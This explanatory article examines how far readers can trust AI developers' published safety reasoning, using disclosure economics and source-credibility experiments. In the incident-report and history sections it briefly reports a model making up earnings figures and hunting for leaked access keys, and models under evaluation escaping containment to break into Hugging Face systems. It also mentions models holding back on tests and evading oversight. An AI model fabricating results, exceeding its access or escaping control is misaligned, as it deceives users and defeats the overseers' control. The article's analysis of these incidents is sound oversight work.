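# Transparency and credibility of AI developers' published safety reasoning

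## What AI developers publish about risk

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about how dangerous they believe those models are and why they went ahead with training them, letting staff use them, or releasing them to the public. These accounts are their published safety reasoning. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok) all publish it. Outsiders depend on them because the developer often holds the only copy of the evidence, such as the unreleased model, the test logs, and the minutes of the meeting where the decision was made. The people who write these documents also work for the company that earns money from the decision.

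### The kinds of document

Five kinds matter most. The developer's own staff write all of them, though outside testers sometimes contribute results.

| Document | Contents | When it appears | Decision behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card, or model card | Test results, known faults and safeguards of a model | With a release or an update | Releasing that model |
| Safety framework | Which capabilities count as dangerous, and what the developer will do when a model has them | A standing policy, revised from time to time | The rules for later training and release |
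| Risk report | The overall risk of the developer's models | Every few months | Continuing to build and run them |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Ideally before that use begins | Starting a training run or a release |
| Incident report | An account of something a model did that nobody intended | After the event | What the developer changed in response |

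OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) illustrates what a system card covers, with sections on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), hallucinations, mental health, and whether the model obeys restrictions and deals honestly with users. Much of this concerns everyday use, while safety frameworks address catastrophic risks. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes how such a framework should work: a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular protections at each one, and is ready to pause if the protections are missing. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and at the Critical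 level it also calls for safeguards during development.

A risk report is broader than a system card because it covers a company's models together and can review earlier decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers three dangers in 186 pages: misaligned models (those with aims their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

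Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and in AI they are still largely something developers hope to achieve. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as an aviation engineer would expect. Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Both statements can be true, but readers need to see the argument itself to judge how rigorous a safety case is.

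Incident reports are the newest type of risk publication to have a regular procedure. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure OpenAI adopted in September. Any employee may flag a case, and safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which usually involve other companies, take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them. In one of the first six cases, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, failed to get the company earnings data it had been asked for, and made up the figures.

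### How the documents came about

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Google has since described the cards as "nutrition labels" for AI models. Developers began publishing safety frameworks four years later. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging the other two, a claim that is self-serving but consistent with the dates. Governments then took up the idea at the Seoul summit of May 2024, where a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish such frameworks. By 2025 twelve developers had done so, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. What counts as compliance remains open to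 dispute. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign group PauseAI accuses Google of violating the commitments with its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic tried out a risk report in the summer of 2025 and made the reports periodic in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy from scratch. The push for incident reports came from an accident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models under evaluation escaped their controls and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's disclosure procedure and its guidelines on safety cases both date from September 2026.

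### Who publishes what in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since 8 July, covers what a risk report must contain, what the company may redact (remove from the public version) and how outside reviewers examine it. Anthropic also keeps a public log of the policy's versions back to 2023, issues system cards with its models, and publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with target dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is an archive of the goals the company has met or altered. One goal, an automated system for finding ways past Anthropic's own weapons filters, was due in January 2027, and Anthropic recorded it as complete in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reads these documents at length, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy is a plan of action Anthropic can change at any time, so readers have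 to trust the company to do what it thinks is right.

OpenAI publishes its system cards on its Deployment Safety Hub. Its main safety policy is still the *Preparedness Framework*. In the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The two frameworks differ in scope. The risk assessments in the *Frontier Governance Framework* cover released models and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the risk is that a model escapes human oversight.

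OpenAI also explains individual decisions in long posts. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why OpenAI now rates its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages, with a safety review required between each: research in sealed computing environments, use by employees, and release to customers. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment.

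Google DeepMind's framework is based on what Google calls Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm. For Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, the company published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach to a general audience. The safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and has sections on independent outside testing. Its longest discussion is about how far Google can trust the model to act without human direction. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), welcomed the report's length but found its account of safeguards vague, which he attributed to trade secrets.

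Meta first set out its policy in the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Musk's xAI issued a draft Risk Management Framework the same month. SpaceX bought xAI a year later, and Musk then announced that it would become SpaceXAI, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. Those grades cover safety practice as a whole, so they are only a rough guide to what each company publishes. Incident reporting is uneven across the industry. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (2026) says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all reported incidents months after they happened.

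### Four layers of one claim

AI developers' published documents contain many statements like "The risk of this model is very low" (an invented example). Such a statement combines a test result, an inference from that result, a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a decision to release the model. Outsiders can check some of these far better than others.

A developer might report that its model solved 6 of 200 laboratory-planning problems in a test of whether it could help with biological weapons. Anyone can check such a **test result** by running the test again if the problems are public and the model is on sale. Often neither is true, because developers keep dangerous questions secret and may test versions without safeguards that are never released to customers. Outsiders can then check only whether the developer published its numbers and what it compared them with. Google's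 model card for Argon reports that attempts to provoke bad behaviour "satisfied required launch thresholds", which does not describe a test that an outsider could rerun. Mowshowitz also noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with one earlier Gemini model and sometimes with another, and that Argon did better every time.

Inferring from a result of 6 out of 200 that "this model could not give an attacker serious help" requires assuming that the testers got the best out of the model, that the problems resemble the real work, and that the model was not holding back because it recognised a test. A developer can make the inference much easier for outsiders to check by writing these assumptions down. Anthropic did so for misalignment in its August risk report, which builds its case from eight numbered claims (the first is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities) and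 lists reasons why they might be wrong. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) reconstructs that argument from the public text alone. It does not cover the report's other two dangers, where the reasoning is less formal.

Readers can follow a developer's safety argument more easily than they can confirm its premises, many of which rest on internal records. Redaction makes confirmation harder still. Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from its pilot report if the text could help people misuse the models, or if it was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit to justify publishing. Outside reviewers may see more than the public does. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluation group METR drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February report. Some inferences are uncertain even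 to the developers who make them. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out a dangerous level of skill at AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Deciding that a "very low" risk is low enough to accept is a judgement. Two readers can agree that a model has a one in ten thousand chance of contributing to a catastrophe and still disagree about whether a company may take that risk on everyone else's behalf. They can also disagree about the baseline. A developer that counts only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models or tools already pose, may approve a dangerous model because its rivals' models are just as dangerous. Testing can't settle these disagreements, but outsiders can check whether the developer wrote down its threshold before it saw the result and whether the wording has stayed the same. This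 takes some care because thresholds can change between reports. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists changes since the previous one to the thresholds for both AI research and biological and chemical weapons. If a threshold is a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", outsiders have no quantity to hold the developer to.

The decision to release a model is the layer most visible from outside, since the release date is public, but the reasons for it are the hardest to see. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the result. Outsiders can compare that procedure with what the company later reports having done, but they cannot tell what the group advised, or whether a competitor's launch date came up, unless OpenAI publishes it. Its November post states only that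 determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, not how often they are. Decisions to hold back a model are even harder to observe. The public knows that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds because OpenAI announced it.

### Openness, belief and tone

Transparency is how much a developer shows, while credibility is how far a statement should change the beliefs of a reader who knows who made it and why. The two often rise together, since detail gives critics something to check, but one can increase without the other. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month lapse that it could have kept to itself and revised its own February verdict for the worse, as *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported. Mowshowitz, who had doubted the value of such reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this one left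 him moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". The report is highly transparent, but its credibility still depends heavily on that assumption, which Anthropic could not confirm by making the report longer.

OpenAI cautions that its incident reports describe individual cases and do not indicate how often models misbehave. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) adds that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after other people made them public. Even if all six reports are accurate, readers cannot tell what share of the incidents they represent.

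An author's tone is also separate from their stake in the conclusion. A disinterested author has nothing to gain or lose from it. Impartial framing is a way of writing in which the author gives no special weight to their own interests, or only sounds that way. An employee with shares in the company can write impartially, and a retired scientist with no stake can write a polemic. Anthropic's August report contains an odd case, a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Even if the criticism is sound, Claude is the company's own product and belongs to the family of models whose safety is in question.

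## When a statement from an interested party should change a reader's mind

A statement is evidence only if its author would have been less likely to make it if it were false. If a company would call its model safe regardless of its test results, readers learn nothing from the claim, even when it is true. Economists have studied the consequences of this idea since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants, salesmen and political advisers. Their results also apply to AI developers, though some of their assumptions fit poorly.

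### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. The reader writes their prior, the probability they gave the claim beforehand, as odds. They then multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk from a new model is low, or odds of 4 to 1. If the risk is low, the developer will say so with probability 0.98. If it isn't, the developer will still say it is with probability 0.70, because its tests may miss the danger or its managers may play it down. (These numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4, so the developer's statement raises the odds to 5.6 to 1, or a probability of about 85%.

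| Evidence | Probability if risk is low | Probability if it is not | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer says the risk is low | 0.98 | 0.70 | 80% | 85% |
| Developer admits it cannot rule the risk out | 0.02 | 0.30 | 80% | 21% |
| Developer says "low", then an independent reviewer agrees | 0.95 | 0.30 | 85% | 95% |
| Developer says "low", then a reviewer who sees only what the developer supplies agrees | 0.95 | 0.80 | 85% | 87% |

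An admission moves the reader much further than an assurance, because a developer with a dangerous model is fifteen times more likely to make it than one with a safe model. The two movements balance on average, though the difference in size may look unfair to the developer. The reader has a 92.4% chance of hearing "low" and going up to 85%, and a 7.6% chance of hearing the admission and going down to 21%, which averages to the original 80%. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes it as a fundamental property of Bayes' rule that nobody can expect new information to push their own beliefs in a particular direction. If every reader became more confident in a developer's model whatever the developer published, those readers would be making a mistake.

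A developer's admission that it cannot rule out a danger is strong evidence of risk only as long as developers with safe models rarely make it. If company lawyers put "we cannot rule out" into every report, the phrase becomes equally likely whether or not the model is safe, and readers should ignore it. An impartial tone is also almost no evidence by itself, because a worried company and a confident one can both employ people who write calmly and present opposing views fairly.

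How much a reviewer's opinion should change a reader's mind depends on what the reviewer can see. If an independent reviewer would catch a dangerous model 70% of the time, their agreement raises a reader's confidence that the model is safe from 85% to about 95%, and their disagreement would lower it to about 29%. A reviewer who works only from the developer's own files will usually repeat the developer's mistakes, so their agreement adds about two points. Readers who treat that reviewer's opinion and the developer's as separate confirmations are counting much of the same evidence twice.

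A developer with a safe model has its own reason to want a reviewer it can't influence. Rasmusen (2008) similarly concluded in *Biased Experts in a Sender-Receiver Model* that a biased party that uses an intermediary to gather and relay information does best when it can't secretly pass its bias on to the intermediary.

### Cheap talk

The example takes the figure of 0.70 as given. Economists explain where such a figure comes from by modeling what an interested party would choose to say. They use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both.

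Suppose a developer publishes a safety document about a model whose safety is a number between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (very safe). The developer knows the number. Readers, who might be customers or regulators, don't know it and consider every value equally likely. They decide how much freedom to give the developer, also from 0 to 1, and want it to match the safety level. The developer wants a little more, the safety level plus a fixed bias *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the freedom granted and its own ideal.

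Bias here means the gap between what the developer would choose and what the reader would choose if both knew the same facts, so even an honest developer can be biased. Profit can create this gap, and so can the developer's knowledge that other people would bear much of the harm from an accident. A developer that sincerely believes the world is better off if it stays ahead of less careful rivals is also biased, because it would release a model that a cautious reader would hold back.

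Even a small bias makes complete honesty unstable. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, a sender whose exact report would be believed can get the decision it prefers by adding its bias to the report. With a bias of 0.1, a developer whose AI system rates 0.4 would report 0.5. Readers would expect this and stop trusting exact numbers. At the other extreme is an outcome economists call babbling, which is always possible. The reader ignores every message, and the sender has no reason to make its messages informative.

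Between the two, coarse messages can still inform readers. Suppose the developer may say only "less safe" or "safe", with the dividing line at *t*. On hearing "less safe", readers know the model's safety is between 0 and *t*, so they choose the midpoint, *t*/2. On hearing "safe", they choose (1 + *t*)/2. A developer exactly on the line would switch messages if it preferred the other one, so it must be indifferent between them. Its ideal, *t* + *b*, must therefore be halfway between the readers' two choices, which gives *t* = (1 − 4*b*)/2.

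With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line falls at 0.3, and readers respond with 0.15 or 0.65. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same figures for this case. A third message is impossible because, by the same reasoning, each band of the scale must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4, and three such bands would not fit between 0 and 1. Halving the bias to 0.05 makes room for three messages. At a bias of 0.25, the dividing line reaches zero, and at that level or above no message carries information.

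Even two usable messages cut the reader's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. "Less safe" places the model within 30% of the scale, while "safe" covers the other 70%. A reader of safety documents should therefore expect reassuring categories to be broad, even when the developer is trying to tell the truth. Without evidence they can check, readers may not be able to believe anything more precise than a phrase such as "very low risk".

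Cheap talk can also fail completely. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field, points out that messages carry information only if different senders want different things from the reader. Every job applicant wants the highest wage, so every applicant claims to be good and the claim carries no information. Similarly, an AI developer's claim that its model is safe is informative only if a developer with a dangerous model would want others to restrain it. It might, if an accident would ruin the company. If developers want maximum freedom whether or not their models are dangerous, their safety claims are as uninformative as the applicants' claims.

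The cut-off at 0.25 comes from a very simple model, and several changes to that model allow more communication. Blume and colleagues show that some communication is possible with a bias up to 0.5 if messages sometimes get garbled. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender who can't credibly state the level of two quantities can still credibly rank them. By that logic, a developer's statement that its model is more dangerous in cyberattacks than in biology may deserve more belief than a statement about either danger alone, provided the developer has a similar stake in both.

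Readers also seldom know how biased a developer is. Blume and colleagues discuss a version of the model, by Morgan and Stocken, in which the receiver is unsure of the sender's bias. A sender who shares the receiver's interests can then reveal bad news exactly, but its good news remains vague because a biased sender would have given it too. This makes it difficult for an impartial developer to reassure readers, who can recognise its impartiality far more easily in its warnings than in its reassurances.

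### When silence is bad news

A developer can be more credible with evidence that outsiders can verify than with claims they can't check. Two papers from 1981 show that a developer with such evidence may have to disclose everything, even if no law requires it.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Each box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside and may keep quiet but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the fullest box labels it, so the seller with the next fullest would look worse by keeping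 quiet and labels it too, and so on down to the emptiest box.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that a salesman who can conceal data but can't misreport it gains nothing by hiding any of it from a sceptical buyer. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as it could be. Whatever the data, the salesman could reveal everything, so he will conceal something only if that leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. But correct estimates must average out to the truth, so they can't be too high in some cases without being too low in others. Concealment therefore never raises the estimate.

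Applied to AI, the theory implies that readers should treat a gap in a system card as a bad result. If a developer's safety framework promises ten tests and the card reports nine, the reader should assume that the tenth went badly. The theory also explains why a vague claim deserves little credit. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no fixed meaning. A developer's claim to have "robust safeguards" can't be verified either, because "robust" has no fixed meaning.

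Developers don't disclose everything, so at least one assumption must fail. Accounting researchers have identified two of the main reasons, and a third comes from how readers behave.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, only firms with sufficiently good news will disclose. Suppose again that safety runs from 0 to 1, that a developer's reward equals the safety level readers believe in, and that publishing proof costs 0.1. If every developer below some threshold stays silent, readers will estimate a silent developer's safety at half the threshold. A developer at the threshold must gain equally from publishing and staying silent, so the threshold is 0.2. If the cost rises to 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.6, and most developers stay silent.

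Publishing detailed results can expose an AI developer's trade secrets or help someone build a weapon. A careful developer would remove details that could help build a weapon whether they were good news or bad, so such a deletion deserves less suspicion than a missing test score. But a developer with something to hide can give the same reason.

**Readers don't know whether the evidence exists.** Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption Milgrom calls extreme. Ronald Dye worked out in 1985 what happens without it. Suppose publishing is free but only three developers in four have a result to publish, and readers can't tell which. In equilibrium, developers with a result below one third hide it. Half of the silent developers then have no result and average 0.5 on the safety scale, while the other half have a bad result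 and average one sixth. Readers therefore estimate one third for any silent developer, which is correct on average but too high for those hiding bad results.

A developer's silence about a test's results should be most informative when the public knows the developer ran the test. If only employees know about an experiment, readers can't notice that its results are missing. A developer that commits in advance to a list of tests makes its later silence about them harder to excuse.

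**Readers aren't sceptical enough.** Unravelling happens only if readers assume the worst about a silent developer. If they instead treat a silent developer as average, every developer below 0.5 will stay silent, and readers will estimate the silent group's safety at 0.5 when its true average is 0.25. The next section covers experiments with real readers that test how common this mistake is.

Readers can't take in everything in a long document. Milgrom also considers a buyer in this position, who can absorb only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the weakest item reported. A reader who sees ten results in a summary of a company's forty tests can make that correction only if they know about the other thirty. Sobel notes that full disclosure also depends on the sender and receiver agreeing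 about which news is better. A model's skill at finding software flaws may please the developer's customers and alarm a regulator, so if the developer doesn't mention it, neither audience can be sure why.

### Costly signals, reputation and penalties

Some claims can't be proved directly but can be supported convincingly by an action. The classic case is Michael Spence's 1973 study of education, as Sobel describes it. Employers can't observe a worker's ability, but they can observe schooling. If schooling is easier for able workers, they can get enough of it that less able workers would rather accept a lower wage than get the same amount. Education then shows ability even if students learn nothing useful.

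A costly action supports a claim only if it costs less for a sender whose claim is true, which economists call the single-crossing condition. Suppose being believed safe is worth $10 million to a developer. An outside test that lets the tester publish anything it finds costs a developer with a safe model $3 million. A developer with a dangerous model would pay the same $3 million and expect to lose another $9 million from damaging findings. Only the safe developer will agree to the test, so agreeing is strong evidence of safety. If the contract lets the developer suppress the findings, the test costs either developer $3 million, so both will agree and readers learn nothing from the agreement.

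By this standard, postponing a release is weaker evidence about a model than it first appears. The lost sales may be similar whether or not the model is dangerous, and a developer whose product isn't ready loses little by waiting. A delay can still be evidence about the developer's motives, since a company that cares about harm to others will be more willing to give up revenue. The section on commercial interests covers real cases.

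Warranties meet the condition better, because a promise to pay for failures costs more to a seller whose product fails more often. Grossman shows that buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. An AI developer could make a similar promise by accepting liability or buying insurance. But the promise would no longer be persuasive for a catastrophe whose damage exceeded the company's assets, because the company would pay everything it owned and no more, however large the damage.

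A signal also works only if readers treat it as informative. The textbook chapter *Signalling* describes an equilibrium in which employers draw no conclusion from education, so no worker gets any. If customers and investors treat open outside testing as a formality, safe developers likewise have no reason to pay for it. If the law requires every developer to commission the test, commissioning it no longer distinguishes one developer from another, although the results may be very informative.

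Reputation can keep a developer honest without a signal or a court. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) starts from the long-standing view among economists that reputations and brand names give firms a reason to keep promises when no outsider enforces them. For this to work, a firm must stand to lose more future business than it gains by cheating today. Suppose a false safety claim would earn a developer $50 million now, and exposure would cost it $400 million in later sales. Honesty is then more profitable as long as the chance of exposure is above one in eight.

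The chance that a false claim will be exposed varies greatly from claim to claim. Millions of users will soon find out whether a model makes up fewer facts than its predecessor. Hardly anyone outside the company can find out whether a model used only by employees tried to evade their oversight. A claim that the yearly risk of catastrophe is one in ten thousand could be badly wrong for decades without anyone noticing. A company's concern for its reputation therefore adds most to the credibility of the everyday parts of a system card and least to that of the parts about rare disasters. Reputation also matters less to a company that expects the next year to decide the race, since later sales then count for less.

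Penalties for false statements affect the same calculation by making a false assurance less likely. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theory assumes either that lying is impossible, as Grossman and Milgrom do, or that it carries no penalty, as in cheap talk. In Kartik's own model, lying is possible but penalized, which is closer to the position of a company that faces fines or lawsuits. In the worked example, a penalty that halved the chance of a false "low" from 0.70 to 0.35 would raise the reader's belief after an assurance from 85% to about 92%.

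The improvement assumes that the developer must say something definite. A penalty for false statements still lets a developer say less, so its documents are likely to contain fewer false sentences and more vague ones. The law can counter this by requiring developers to disclose particular facts as well as forbidding false statements. A later section covers how far current law does this.

### When the developer does not know the risk

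Nearly all these models assume that the sender knows the facts. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender observes the true state before speaking, and Grossman concludes that the seller "discloses the truth when he knows it". An AI developer often doesn't know the truth. Its tests may fail to reveal what a model can do, and some of the dangers have never occurred.

Bayes' rule needs no change to account for honest error, because the 0.70 in the example can include it. Suppose that when the risk isn't low, the developer's tests miss it 60% of the time, and that when they do find it, the developer still says "low" a quarter of the time. That gives 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70. Making this developer perfectly honest would raise the reader's belief after an assurance from 85% to only about 87%. Halving the rate at which its tests miss the danger, without changing its honesty, would raise belief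 to about 89%. Other numbers could reverse the order, but a reader who asks only whether the company is sincere may overlook the larger source of error. Similarly, an outside reviewer who reruns the developer's tests can expose false reporting but will miss the dangers those tests miss.

The arguments about cheap talk and unravelling need more adjustment. A developer that has only a rough estimate can still shade it, so coarse messages remain likely. Unravelling becomes weaker because "we don't know" is now a plausible reason for silence, as in Dye's case. Vague knowledge also makes the costs of disclosure matter more. *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), a note in an accounting journal, reports a later result of Verrecchia's that firms disclose less readily when their information is less precise, because withholding it does them less harm. Information about AI risk is imprecise, so theory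 predicts that even companies that have found nothing terrible will often stay silent about it.

A developer that doesn't know the risk can still persuade readers, without saying anything false, by choosing how to investigate it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a prosecutor who knows no more than the judge but designs the investigation and must report its result. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that produces the most convictions always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. The judge knows how the investigation was designed but still convicts 60% of defendants, because an incriminating result makes guilt exactly as likely as innocence.

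A safety test can work the same way as the investigation. Suppose that 30 of 100 possible models are safe, and that readers will accept a model that is at least as likely to be safe as not. A perfect test would pass only the 30 safe models. The developer can get more models accepted with a lenient test that passes all the safe models and 30 of the 70 dangerous ones. Readers then accept 60 models, half of which are dangerous, even though the developer reports the test results truthfully and in full. If readers instead required 90% confidence that a model was safe, the developer's best test could pass only about 3 of the dangerous models.

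The calculation assumes that readers know how lenient the test is. They may not, and a developer that privately suspects a problem with its model can pick the tests least likely to reveal it. The choice of test is therefore also evidence, because a company confident in its safeguards has more reason to hire the most aggressive attackers it can find than a company that is unsure of its safeguards.

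A developer can also decline to investigate. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) adds a cost of learning to Crawford and Sobel's model, so that the sender decides what to find out before it speaks. The sender then reports everything it has learned, because it doesn't seek out information it would later want to hide. A safety report from such a developer would leave out only what the developer had chosen not to investigate, so searching the company's files for suppressed results would turn up nothing. A reviewer would have to ask which tests a disinterested investigator would have paid for and check whether the developer had run them.

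## Experiments on impartial tone and declared interests

Impartial framing can make readers trust a safety document more without making it any more reliable. Their trust is deserved if relying on the document brings them closer to the truth. Most experiments measure only trust, because the researchers asked people for their opinions or used invented evidence with no true answer. In a few, participants played games in which they guessed a number the researchers knew, so the researchers could also measure whether relying on advice made people more accurate. All the experiments below used topics other than AI safety, from antihistamines to jars of coins, so the results apply to AI developers only by analogy.

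### Author, standpoint and style

"Disinterested" can describe an author who has nothing at stake, a standpoint that counts everyone's costs and benefits equally, or a style that sounds calm and balanced. Outsiders can often check whether an author has a stake by looking up shareholdings, contracts and employers. They can only partly check whether the standpoint is impartial, using the costs and benefits the author lists. Anyone can see the style, but it is very easy to fake.

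In the introduction to version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic claims an impartial standpoint, saying it aims to make the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". For models that can automate AI research, it promises that at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party" will review its risk reports. Anthropic doesn't call itself disinterested, and could not accurately do so because it sells the models.

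An impartial standpoint can change a developer's decision. In an invented example, releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion, give users another $5 billion of benefit, and carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 billion, more than the $7 billion of benefits, so a developer that counted everyone equally would hold the model back. A developer worth $500 billion that counted only its own money would release it, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything costs it $50 million on average, far less than the $2 billion it would earn.

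But the impartial standpoint determines only how much each person's gains and losses count, not how likely a disaster is. If the developer's staff put the chance of disaster at 1 in 20,000, the expected cost falls to $5 billion and the same calculation favours release. Nobody can measure such a chance precisely, so staff who prefer release can underestimate it without meaning to, and their published reasoning will still give everyone equal weight.

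Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. This argument is about risk to the world, not the company's profit, and it may be correct, but it also supports the decision that earns Anthropic money. It depends on a forecast of what competitors would do, and Anthropic concedes that the situation hasn't arisen yet. In the policy, Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. That promise gives some help to readers who doubt the forecast.

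The sociologist Robert Merton saw disinterestedness as a property of an institution whose members check one another. On his view, a single author can't have it alone, whatever their motives or tone. In a 1942 essay he listed it among the norms of science, alongside the sharing of results and organized scepticism. He thought scientists want fame and promotion like anyone else, but their colleagues can repeat their work, and they lose standing if it fails. He attributed the rarity of fraud in science more to this policing than to scientists' character.

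Merton also noted that scientists mostly answer to other experts, whereas doctors and lawyers serve clients who can't judge their work. He expected scientists' policing of one another to weaken, and abuse to increase, wherever they came to depend on the public's opinion instead. A developer publishing a system card is close to that position, because even the experts among its readers usually can't repeat the tests. By writing like a scientist, it can gain some of the respect given to science without facing most of its checks.

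Other scholars object that a neutral tone can hide an interest. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, complained in 1988 about scientists who write as if they see everything from nowhere. Every author works somewhere and for someone, and impersonal prose makes that easy to forget. A sentence such as "the remaining risk was judged acceptable" leaves out who judged it. If the author had written "our chief executive judged the remaining risk acceptable", readers would know whose interests to consider. Defenders of neutral prose can answer that it directs attention to the evidence, which is what readers should judge. That is a good answer unless the company keeps the evidence in its files, where readers can't examine it.

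### The same words from different sources

Readers judge a text's fairness partly by its source. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a Yale history course identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Of the students, 94% considered Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% considered *Pravda* trustworthy. The other articles covered antihistamines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards, and again four weeks later. The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions, each of whom had read four articles.

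Hovland and Weiss counted the changes of opinion towards each article's position and subtracted the changes away from it. The net figure was 23.0% of cases for the trusted sources and 6.6% for the distrusted ones. The effect varied with the subject. On submarines, the figures were 36% and zero, but on cinemas, a gossip columnist whom few students trusted was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. The students learned the facts about equally well from either kind of source, scoring 84% and 82% on a quiz.

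The students also reported whether each author had presented both sides fairly and whether the facts justified the conclusion. Of the answers, 66% called the trusted author fair, against 55% for the distrusted author, a gap that could be chance. The trusted author's conclusion was called justified in 58% of answers, against 42% for the distrusted author's, a gap that is harder to explain by chance. Readers' judgments of whether reasoning is sound and balanced therefore depend partly on what they already think of the author. A developer with a good reputation will probably seem more reasonable than a disliked competitor that publishes the same report.

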